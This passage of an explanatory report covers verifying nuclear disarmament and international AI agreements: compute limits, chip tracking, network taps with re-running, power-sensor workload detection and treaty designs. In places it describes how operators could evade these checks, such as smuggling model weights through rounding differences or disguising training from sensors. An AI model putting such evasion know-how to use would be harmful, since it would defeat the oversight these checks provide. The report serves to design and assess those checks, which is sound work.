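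Real counts vary at random by about their square root, so most totals would fall within about 60 of 1,000, and 1,150 would still stand out. This variation could also reveal the secret. If the host always loaded exactly 750 counts into the centre detector, only the 250 neutrons from the warhead would vary, by about 16. Inspectors who saw many tests could measure that variation and square it to recover roughly 250. The host therefore has to vary the loaded counts at random too, so that every total varies by the square root of 1,000, or about 32, whatever the warhead looks like.

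A dishonest host could load the centre detector with 600 counts instead of 750 so that the fake would pass. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test. If the host loads one set for a real warhead and the other for a fake, there is a one in two chance that the inspectors will pair them the way it needs. With new detectors each round, its chance of going undetected is 1 in 32 after five rounds and about 1 in 1,000 after ten. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of zero-knowledge methods, describes the same procedure with two sealed films, each carrying the inverse image of the object. A matching object turns both films a flat grey.

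The method needs no electronic information barrier because the detectors never hold the secret image on its own. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) turned the theory into a working system that compares test objects.

The method still needs a genuine reference warhead. Inspectors might pick one at random from a deployed missile, since a government is unlikely to rely on missiles with dummies on top, but few governments would let them take it away. The host also has to position each warhead precisely. If an honest host put one down slightly crooked, the totals would no longer be flat and could reveal some of the warhead's outline. Fast neutrons also pass through different isotopes of uranium in much the same way, so inspectors would need another measurement to detect a swap of weapons-grade uranium for a harmless kind.

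Researchers have since applied the same idea to records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads. A state would commit to encoded records that it could not change later, then prove that the records complied with a treaty without revealing where its warheads were. The system combines mathematical functions trusted by different sides, including a Russian standard, to address the problem of sharing one device in software. It could expose inconsistent records but could not verify that a listed warhead was real. Researchers have proposed similar methods for data centres.

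### Governments that stay away

No state has yet accepted an obligation to let non-weapon states verify the dismantlement of its warheads. Three of the five nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily taken part in the exercises. Russia and China observed the first phase of the IPNDV and then stopped attending.

Russia sets out its objections in *Российский вклад в доклад Генсекретаря ООН 80-й сессии ГА ООН*, a submission to the UN secretary-general. It argues that inspection methods depend on the terms of a particular treaty, so designing them in advance is pointless. It also says that governments cannot share sensitive weapons data with "verifiers" from non-nuclear countries, so joint work with those countries must either imitate verification without reflecting real conditions or risk spreading secrets.

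The exercises partly support this. Using cobalt and an invented bomb in Norway protected secrets but made it impossible to test whether inspectors could recognise a real weapon. But Russia presents a choice between imitation and leaks, which leaves out the information barrier that its own experts spent six years developing with the IAEA. The joint working group concluded in 2002 that inspectors could use its methods on any form of plutonium without learning weapons information. Russia has not explained what has changed since then.

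China has had some contact with this research. A timeline by AWE (2016), the British weapons establishment, lists a 2014 exchange with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. In 2025 China told the other NPT members that disarmament verification could build trust, but that the "relevant parties" should negotiate the specific measures. That wording would allow the nuclear-armed states to settle the terms among themselves.

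In January 2025 a working group of non-weapon states under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, argued that inspectors did not need weapons data. A state giving up its arsenal could place all its fissile material and production plants under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors would check that nothing was missing. This would avoid the initialization problem, because it would no longer matter which object had been a warhead. But it works only for a state that gives up all its weapons. The United States and Russia could not use it to verify a cut from 4,000 warheads to 3,000 unless they also opened the material in the remaining 3,000 to inspection.

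In 2025 Brazil and Norway asked the UN General Assembly to create a group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification. In committee, 170 states voted in favour and two, Russia and the United States, voted against, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

The United States said it shared the goal of better verification but objected to the "extensive costs" (United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025)). The UN was short of money, but the plan was for 21 experts to meet for a total of eight weeks over nearly three years, a small expense compared with building an inspection system after a treaty needs one. The General Assembly approved the group in December 2025, and it will first meet in January 2027 at the earliest. Its members will serve in a personal capacity, so their recommendations will not oblige any government to admit an inspector.

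## 2023 to 2026: how rules on advanced AI could be verified

Inspectors at a warhead workshop need to know that a bomb is real without learning how it works. Inspectors at an AI data centre would similarly need to know which programs ran on the chips without exposing the owner's models, code or customer data. No treaty provides for such inspections yet, but researchers have designed several kinds and tested parts of them on real chips.

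### Rules an inspector could check

A checkable rule refers to something people can count or compare. Nobody could inspect whether states were following a treaty that only asked them to develop AI responsibly. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives some examples of checkable rules. A data centre's operator might promise that its chips only run finished models and never train new ones, or that they run a specific model that has passed agreed tests.

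Other rules would limit compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them set a hard limit on a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁷, a thousand times more.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick in this field, and each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations, it would need:

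10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same data centre would reach the lowest of the four limits in about three days and the highest in about eight years.

A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026).

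Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a limit on training compute would have to fall over time to cover the same dangers. Even if inspectors confirmed that everyone was obeying the limit, it might not make AI safer.

### Why inspectors would start with chips

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because chips take up space and need electricity and cooling. By contrast, anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, and a better training method may fit on a few pages.

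Few companies can make the most advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they use. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record each new chip and track it to a data centre.

AI chips, like plutonium, are scarce and hard to produce. But plutonium gives off radiation that helps inspectors identify it, while a chip running an approved chatbot looks the same as one training a forbidden model. Counting chips is therefore not enough, and most of the research is about how to find out what they are doing.

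### What the nuclear record suggests

In 2023, Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying AI rules would pose no problem harder than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. Nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their missiles. Disclosing the location of a data centre is a small step by comparison. Baker also roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centres would be at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

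For the conclusion to hold, researchers would have to develop an affordable way to check chips without exposing the work running on them. Governments would also have to set up a limited system early and be ready to expand it, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors, for example, began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear plants.

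Baker concedes that governments give AI security a fairly low priority and may not accept such costly verification for it. The comparison also relies on treaties that states managed to conclude. The United States once decided that no inspections could adequately verify the proposed ban on fissile material production, and including that ban would have made the comparison less encouraging.

### Three analyses from 2025

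Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider computing on the scale of thousands of chips working for months in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide verification into four questions. Did the declared computations happen as described? Do the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require? Did the known data centres run any undeclared computations? Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

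Baker and colleagues propose six ways to answer these questions. One uses security features inside the chips. Two attach separate equipment, either network taps that copy the data passing between chips or sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. They think each could eventually verify compliance without the others, so a state that defeated one could still be caught by the other five.

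Harack and colleagues rate how well different kinds of agreement could be verified. They judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This judgement is fairly optimistic, since they reach it even though they assume that developers will learn to spread training across many small data centres and that algorithms will improve quickly. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, even after five years.

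In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) start from what governments might want to achieve. The *Summary* published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they did the work, gives three examples: knowing where the chips are, confirming that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certifying the results of tests on models.

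For the first of these goals, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. Chips that report their location would need better protection against tampering. Certifying tests looks hardest, because the tests are not keeping up with AI. MIRI believes building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has a strong reason to want verification to work.

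All three analyses focus on chips and recommend combining several methods. They also broadly agree that visits, interviews and whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon, while the technical methods need years of development. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the field is small. Scher is also one of Harack's co-authors, as is Miles Brundage, who worked with Baker on the six approaches.

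### Record, sample and re-run

Much of the technical work now aims at one type of system. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that MIRI also publishes, describes the whole process, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for the recording equipment. Suppose an American data centre has promised to run only approved models and China is checking whether it does.

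Technicians first put a network tap on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The tap records the requests coming in and the answers going out. Guards, cameras and radio sensors must ensure that data cannot leave any other way.

The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. China receives only the hashes, and nobody can work backwards from them to the data. The American operator keeps the full records but can't undetectably alter them later, because an altered record would no longer match its hash.

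Later, China picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must put the records for those hashes into a sealed facility with no outside connection. Computers there confirm that the records match the hashes, then give the recorded requests to the approved model and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If the data centre had been running a different model, the answers would differ. China learns only the agreed result, such as pass or fail, as with the information barriers for warheads.

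The hard part is getting two rivals to trust the equipment. In their draft, Cankaya and colleagues assume that neither government trusts a processor the other has made, even after inspecting it. They avoid this problem by using a glass splitter to divide the light in an optical fibre. Everything the tap sends to China also goes to the American operator, who can check that it contains only hashes. In the sealed facility, several different machines repeat the calculation and cross-check their results.

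The proposals differ on where the sealed facility should be. In the draft, confidential data never leaves the monitored site. Harack and colleagues propose a separate data centre that both sides have verified, and discuss putting it on neutral ground. The draft leaves zero-knowledge proofs as a later option, once they are mature enough for this use. Researchers have already adapted these proofs for comparing warheads.

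This would be a substantial verification burden. The operator would have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required, and let outsiders inspect the wiring and watch who entered the building. The draft's target is to keep the cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent, but nobody has built the full system.

### Getting exactly the same answer twice

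Re-running works best if the same model gives exactly the same answer both times, but on AI chips it often seems not to. The chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

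If inspectors have to accept small differences, an operator could use those differences to hide information in approved answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips this way in under three days.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness comes from differences in how the model is run. On several types of Nvidia chip, two runs matched to the last digit if the chip type, software, settings and number of requests processed together were the same, except in a few programs where the order of addition depends on chance timing. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a small model from start to finish. An operator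 that logged the right details would then have no excuse for a mismatch. These tests covered running models, not training them. Training is a much longer computation, and re-running all of it could take as much computing as the original.

### How many records to check

Inspectors could not re-run everything, but they would not need to. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

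1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. With 3,200 checks, the chance of finding at least one misreported record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent.

The total number of records hardly affects the chance of detecting a given rate of misreporting. If the data centre produced 100 million records that day, 3,200 checks would cover only 0.003 per cent of them and work just as well. An operator that misreported one record in 10,000 would have about a 73 per cent chance of going undetected for one day, but less than a one in 10,000 chance of going undetected for 30 days.

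Computers could re-run thousands of computations a day, while New START inspectors could check only a handful of missiles a year, so small violations would be much easier to catch. But re-runs could expose only false records. However many were done, they would miss a computation that left no record because a cable had no tap or the whole data centre was secret.

A mismatch would not always mean cheating, because chips make occasional errors and the checking software could have faults. The draft therefore calls for the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate one, with the operator disclosing more at each stage until both sides know the cause. IAEA inspectors similarly have to judge whether error or cheating explains why a plant's nuclear material accounts are 2 kg short.

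### Measuring power

Sensors are a simpler way to check whether chips are training a model or just running one. Training includes a step that updates the model, and sensors can detect that step in the chip's power use.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings on nine types of Nvidia chip, sampling once a second the readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the most difficult disguised training when the software had not seen that kind of disguise before. The method also depends on readings that the operator cannot falsify, which current chips do not guarantee. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes measurements that might still be useful when inspectors trust neither the chip nor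 the computer it sits in.

An inspector's own sensor partly avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and their software distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. When they disguised the training in four ways, the software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent after they added another test. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

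*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes software that learns what declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson reported that it caught all 188 hidden periods of training in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the software has to learn from honest recordings. If the operator tampers with them, it may miss training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

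The false alarm rate looks low for one chip, but at the same rate a large data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should affect thousands of chips at once, but a test on one chip cannot show whether that would work. The model in this test was also tiny by commercial standards, with 168 million adjustable numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp used models with 4 to 21 billion. Both tests used an H200 that Amodo hosted, so their results may not carry over to other chips.

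### From laboratory to data centre

Work on the recording equipment has progressed less than work on the sensors. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. They point out that existing commercial equipment can process traffic at the higher speed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open practical questions, such as whether the light is still strong enough after splitting and whether factories could make enough taps in time.

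Two companies plan to test more complete systems. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, plans to use two servers with a total of 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute in Europe. It wants to check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid Computing promises that the institute will design its own attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan first, and promises to publish the results even if they are bad. The project has 18 months to do this. Lucid warns that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress review by Amodo, which rated the security of the re-running servers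 and the installation of taps as not on track.

Both companies develop verification equipment and have an interest in the field's success, which makes these admissions more believable. The admissions also fit the finding of a review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms not yet good enough for governments to use. Laboratory tests since then have strengthened the case for power sensors and exact re-runs, but they have not shown that either would work in a commercial data centre whose owner was trying to cheat.

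### Finding data centres from outside

Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would miss a secret one, just as early safeguards missed Iraq's undeclared sites. But large data centres are hard to hide. One with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

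A lower compute limit makes hidden sites harder to rule out, because smaller sites can exceed it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. At the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ operations, a 1,000-chip site could exceed the limit in about a month, and satellites would probably not identify the building.

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the threshold assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state making a serious effort might conceal a data centre with 10,000 chips and perhaps, with difficulty, one with 100,000.

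Satellite images also don't reliably show what a data centre is for. Scher and Thiergart expect visual and infrared monitoring to be feasible within a year, but doubt that the images could distinguish AI data centres from others. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six approaches.

Measuring pollution from space can sometimes help with verification. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes how a NASA instrument measured exhaust from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, then the largest working data centre in the United States, which had about 770,000 chips and needed nearly a gigawatt. The method works only for data centres with their own gas plants, and the instrument covers the contiguous United States but not China. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines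 whether heat, sound or images could reveal a data centre under the sea.

Electricity companies' records could help find data centres that burn no gas on site, because most data centres use a lot of power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and a foreign inspector would need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records.

Sales records could also help investigators find chips. The research group Epoch AI has located data centres that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

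Six of the eight proposals that they compared also include challenge inspections, though these might go unused, as they apparently have under the CWC.

### Who could run each check

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the methods for finding data centres by the cooperation they require. The table extends this sorting to the other checks and lists who could operate them.

| Method | Who could operate it | What the inspected side must provide | Position in late 2026 |
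|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite images | Any state that can buy them | Nothing | In use |
| Spy satellites, intercepted messages and informants | States with strong intelligence services | Nothing | In use |
| Electricity records | Any state, by agreement | Records from utilities | Feasible for large sites |
| Visits to count chips | Any state or an international body | Entry to data centres | Could start almost at once |
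| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any state or an international body | Access to staff, and protection for them | Could start fairly soon |
| Power sensors | Any state or an international body | Entry, and honest sample recordings | Tested on single chips |
| Network taps and re-running | Chip-making states on their own; others with help | Entry, stored records and a sealed facility | Parts tested |
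| Security features in chips | Chip-making states | Chips with those features | Not secure enough against a determined state |
| Tracking new chips | Chip-making states, or inspectors they admit | Entry to factories | Proposed |

Power sensors look the most accessible of the technical methods, since Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that anyone can buy. Security features inside chips look the least accessible. The United States could ask Nvidia to add them, but China would have to trust an American design, and a country with no chip industry would always have to trust a foreign one.

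Network taps and re-running fall in between. Cankaya's software shows that exact re-runs may not need AI chips. But if a government trusts only processors made at home, as the draft assumes, Brazil or Nigeria could not build a tap or a re-running machine that it fully trusted. Either country could instead have an American device and a Chinese one run the same check, and accept the answer only if the two results matched. That would protect it from the United States or China acting alone, but not from a flaw in both devices or a deal between the two powers.

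## 2025 to 2026: whether AI verification could bind the United States and China equally

The United States can keep IAEA inspectors out of its warhead factories without weakening the main promise of the NPT, because that promise is to stop other countries from getting the bomb. An AI treaty that exempted secret work in the United States and China would achieve little, because most of the leading AI developers it is meant to restrain are American or Chinese.

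Some AI agreements could work even if they exempted some countries from inspection. Governments might agree only to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, or from countries that have not built any. Inspecting American data centres would then add little, much as inspecting American nuclear power stations adds little to nuclear safeguards. A limit on how powerful AI may become could not allow such exemptions for leading countries, because a single secret project in one of them could exceed it.

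### What a small exclusion would leave out

Suppose a country has 8 million AI chips. It opens 95 per cent of them to inspection and excludes the rest as secret, much as the United States excludes sites from its Additional Protocol. The excluded part is:

8,000,000 × 0.05 = 400,000 chips

That is enough for four training runs of 100,000 chips each. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, each run would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. It would pass 10²⁴, the strictest limit in current proposals, in about seven hours.

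In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China had 15 per cent. If those shares hold for the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide, the United States has roughly 15 million and China 3 million. A 5 per cent exclusion would then cover about 750,000 American chips, nearly as many as Colossus 2 held, and about 150,000 Chinese ones. The survey covered only a minority of the world's computing power, so the actual split could be quite different, but either exclusion would probably be large enough for a major training run.

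A percentage is therefore a poor way to limit an exclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by MIRI researchers that includes a full draft treaty, argues that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". If negotiators capped unmonitored chips at 10,000 per country, the United States could exclude about 0.07 per cent of its stock and China about 0.3 per cent.

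Even a fixed number of secret chips would become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 100,000 secret chips could do after two years what would have taken 900,000 at the start. Partly for this reason, their draft agreement bans research into such methods.

A national security exclusion would also remove the need to hide a data centre. One with 100,000 chips is easy to see from space, so a government would struggle to deny that it existed. Under the exclusion, the government could admit that the building was there and refuse to discuss what happened inside.

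Most of the excluded chips might be analysing satellite images or running approved software rather than training a forbidden model. But a rival could not know that, and would probably demand an exclusion of the same size for itself.

### One limit for everyone, two countries in charge

The MIRI draft sets the same technical limits for every party. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. The first limit is below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect.

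The choice of 16 chips follows from the other limits. At lower numerical precision and half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring starts, and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore cheat with an undeclared group of chips, but only very slowly.

Political control is much less equal. An Executive Council governs the treaty. At first its only members are the United States and China, but it can admit others later. A separate technical body does the daily work, but either council member can veto its decisions.

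| Matter | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned | Banned |
| Groups of more than 16 H100s | Declared and monitored | Declared and monitored |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, in any country | Inspectors from both must approve it | No vote |
| Challenge inspections | May request them, and each can block any of them | May request them |
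| Inspection data | Receive all of it | No such right |
| Amendments | Adopt them together, and each can block them | May recommend them |
| Regular budget | Pay for it | Do not pay |

These rights go further than those of the nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. An American official cannot use the NPT to approve or stop a fuel shipment inside Brazil. The two leaders would also carry some heavier burdens. They would pay the regular budget, and a Chinese inspector in an American data centre could stop an American company's medium-sized training run.

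The most serious defect is the veto on challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the CWC, but under the CWC the suspected state takes no part in the decision and only a large majority can stop an inspection. The MIRI draft requires the council to agree unanimously and lets a member vote on its own case. If France suspected a secret American training run, the United States could block the inspection by voting no. The same rule would let it block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

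The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. Like the OPCW's ceiling on industry visits, this limit is the same for every country but helps those with the most sites.

Scher and colleagues defend the two-country council as a reflection of where power lies. They argue that no treaty would work without the United States and China, and that a small council can act quickly. These are reasons for both countries to sit on the council, but not for either to have a veto over inspections of itself. The treaty could bar a suspected state from voting without changing the rest of the design, although this might make it harder for Washington and Beijing to accept.

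Equal limits can also have unequal effects. The draft lets countries keep running their existing models, so the United States would keep most of its lead. China might object that this would make its disadvantage permanent. Pakistan objects to a ban on fissile material production for the same reason, and better verification would not settle either dispute.

### Proof in place of a right to refuse

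The MIRI draft handles secret sites better. It allows lighter access where national security is at stake, with fewer foreign visitors and more automatic equipment. But if the technical body cannot be sure enough that the chips comply with the rules, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must be able to confirm that they stay off.

An army might use a data centre with 20,000 chips to plan military supplies and not want Chinese inspectors to see its software. It could cover the screens and machines and show only the cables. Training a large model needs very fast links between chips, while a finished model can run on slower ones, so if inspectors confirmed that the cables were slow, they would have some evidence that nobody was training large models there. If the army refused to show even the cables, it would have to turn the chips off.

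This is managed access with a penalty for giving too little proof. The CWC has no such automatic penalty, and the 1998 American law on chemical inspections lets the President refuse entry without offering any proof.

The veto is a problem here too, because the United States could use it to overrule an order from the technical body to switch off American chips. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that different inspection rules for different sites might harm the treaty if other countries saw them as unfair. A common standard of proof would help, provided that someone other than the host judged whether the host had met it.

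### Two inspectors or one inspectorate

The simplest alternative is for the United States and China to inspect each other and leave everyone else out. New START worked this way, and each side behaved well partly because it wanted the same access in return. Such a deal would need no special rights over other countries.

The exchange would be less balanced than the one with Russia, however. American and Russian arsenals were similar, so each side learned about as much as it revealed. If American companies are ahead, Chinese inspectors would learn more from an American data centre than American inspectors would from a Chinese one. China might worry more about revealing where its chips are, since a country with fewer chips loses more if a rival locates them all. The inspections could also stop whenever relations broke down, as they did with Russia, and other countries would then know no more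 about either side than they do today.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines bilateral verification, including how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways to check them. The Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western AI scientists together, published the paper on 24 November, with authors from both countries.

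The paper concerns cooperation between two countries and does not set up a body to govern others, so it gives the two no special powers like those in the MIRI draft. It is also not binding, and Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities. The paper's main value for now may be that American and Chinese specialists can put their names to the same text.

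In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University proposed a new international inspectorate. The proposal developed from a two-day research event with about 60 arms control specialists and students. The inspectorate would be organised like the OPCW but rely mainly on continuous monitoring, as the nuclear test ban does. It would collect electricity data, chip export records, patterns in cloud computing use and measurements that companies supply voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when the data looked unusual or a government asked.

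Unusual data could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any government making an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. This explanation fits Syria, which had Russia's support, but it fits Iran less well, because the United States had its own reasons for not requesting an inspection there. An automatic trigger could help in both cases.

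AI verification would need to be very accurate. Suppose the inspectorate watches 500 large data centres and its software raises a false alarm at each of them once in 1,000 days. That makes about 180 false alarms a year. If 300 of the data centres are American, about 110 of those alarms would lead to needless inspections in the United States. Negotiators would want to raise the threshold for an alarm, and the leading powers would have the most influence over the new level.

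The Uppsala proposal gives the United States and China no special rights, so it is formally the most equal of the three. It is also the least detailed, and it deliberately does not address whether the two countries would accept it. The governments and companies under inspection would supply some of the data, and a country could stop sending voluntary measurements without breaking any rule.

Hiring inspectors is a practical obstacle. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that could not pay those salaries might have to borrow experts from the countries it was inspecting.

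Of these options, an international inspectorate with automatic triggers and a duty to offer proof would come closest to binding the United States and China equally. Mutual inspection looks easier to start because only two governments have to agree. It could perhaps become an international inspectorate later if the first agreement let international staff join the inspections and see the results.

### Obstacles at home and abroad

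Military AI is probably the hardest obstacle, because both governments will want to keep some data centres secret. The army example shows how inspectors might check, without learning what the existing models do, that nobody is training a new one. If the treaty also limits what finished models may do, this check does not cover those limits, which Scher and colleagues say are much harder to verify.

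Researchers in both countries suggest much the same way to protect trade secrets. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes ways for one side to run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to the other without revealing the data. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can show outsiders that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's internal numbers or its data. Like re-running, such a proof cannot detect a computation that nobody submits for checking.

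Companies may resist verification for reasons that cryptography doesn't remove. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. They didn't reach a deal, even though both companies are American and the models were already on sale.

The American constitution would complicate inspections of private data centres. As with chemical challenge inspections, the government might need a criminal search warrant if an owner refused entry. Scher and colleagues point out that the government already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors present. Congress could likewise make inspection a condition of operating a large data centre. Courts would have to uphold that condition, however. The Supreme Court noted in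 2015 that it had recognised only four industries as so closely regulated that their owners had no reasonable expectation of privacy. These constitutional protections would not justify refusing inspectors at a government data centre.

A treaty also needs 67 of the Senate's 100 votes if every senator takes part. The CWC got enough votes, but the nuclear test ban got only 48 in 1999. A President could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majorities, as happened with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. That would require fewer Senate votes, but Congress could still add a right to refuse inspections to the law carrying out the agreement.

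The CWC left no room for a right to refuse inspections, but Congress created one anyway, so stricter wording in an AI treaty might not help much. A better safeguard would be that if one side used its own law to refuse an inspection, the other could immediately suspend the same kind of access until the first side relented. China would need watching too, because a government can obstruct inspectors through security rules and delays without passing a public law.

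Two leading powers that trusted each other's inspections might use them to control other countries. The MIRI draft comes close to this, because Washington and Beijing could together loosen the limits, block other countries' training runs and refuse to admit new members to the council. The draft also permits cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, against any state that is developing superintelligence. In practice, a strike on Brazil or India seems more likely than one on the United States or China.

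If the treaty prevented a disaster, everyone might benefit, including countries with no say in running it. But non-weapon states have heard a similar argument about the NPT for more than half a century and still resent that treaty's inequality.

Other countries would have more bargaining power over AI than most had over nuclear weapons, because companies in the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control essential steps in making advanced chips. These companies could sell only to data centres under international inspection, much as uranium exporters insisted on peaceful use. The United States and China could retaliate, and China is trying to make more of its own chips, so this advantage may not last.

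Taiwan's position would be awkward because China regards Taiwan as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan through an agreement with the United States even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

AI safety became a formal subject of talks at the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats this as one of the summit's most important results. The two governments were also competing over chips, companies and military uses of AI, and the Asia Society expected them to disagree over access and verification, among other things.

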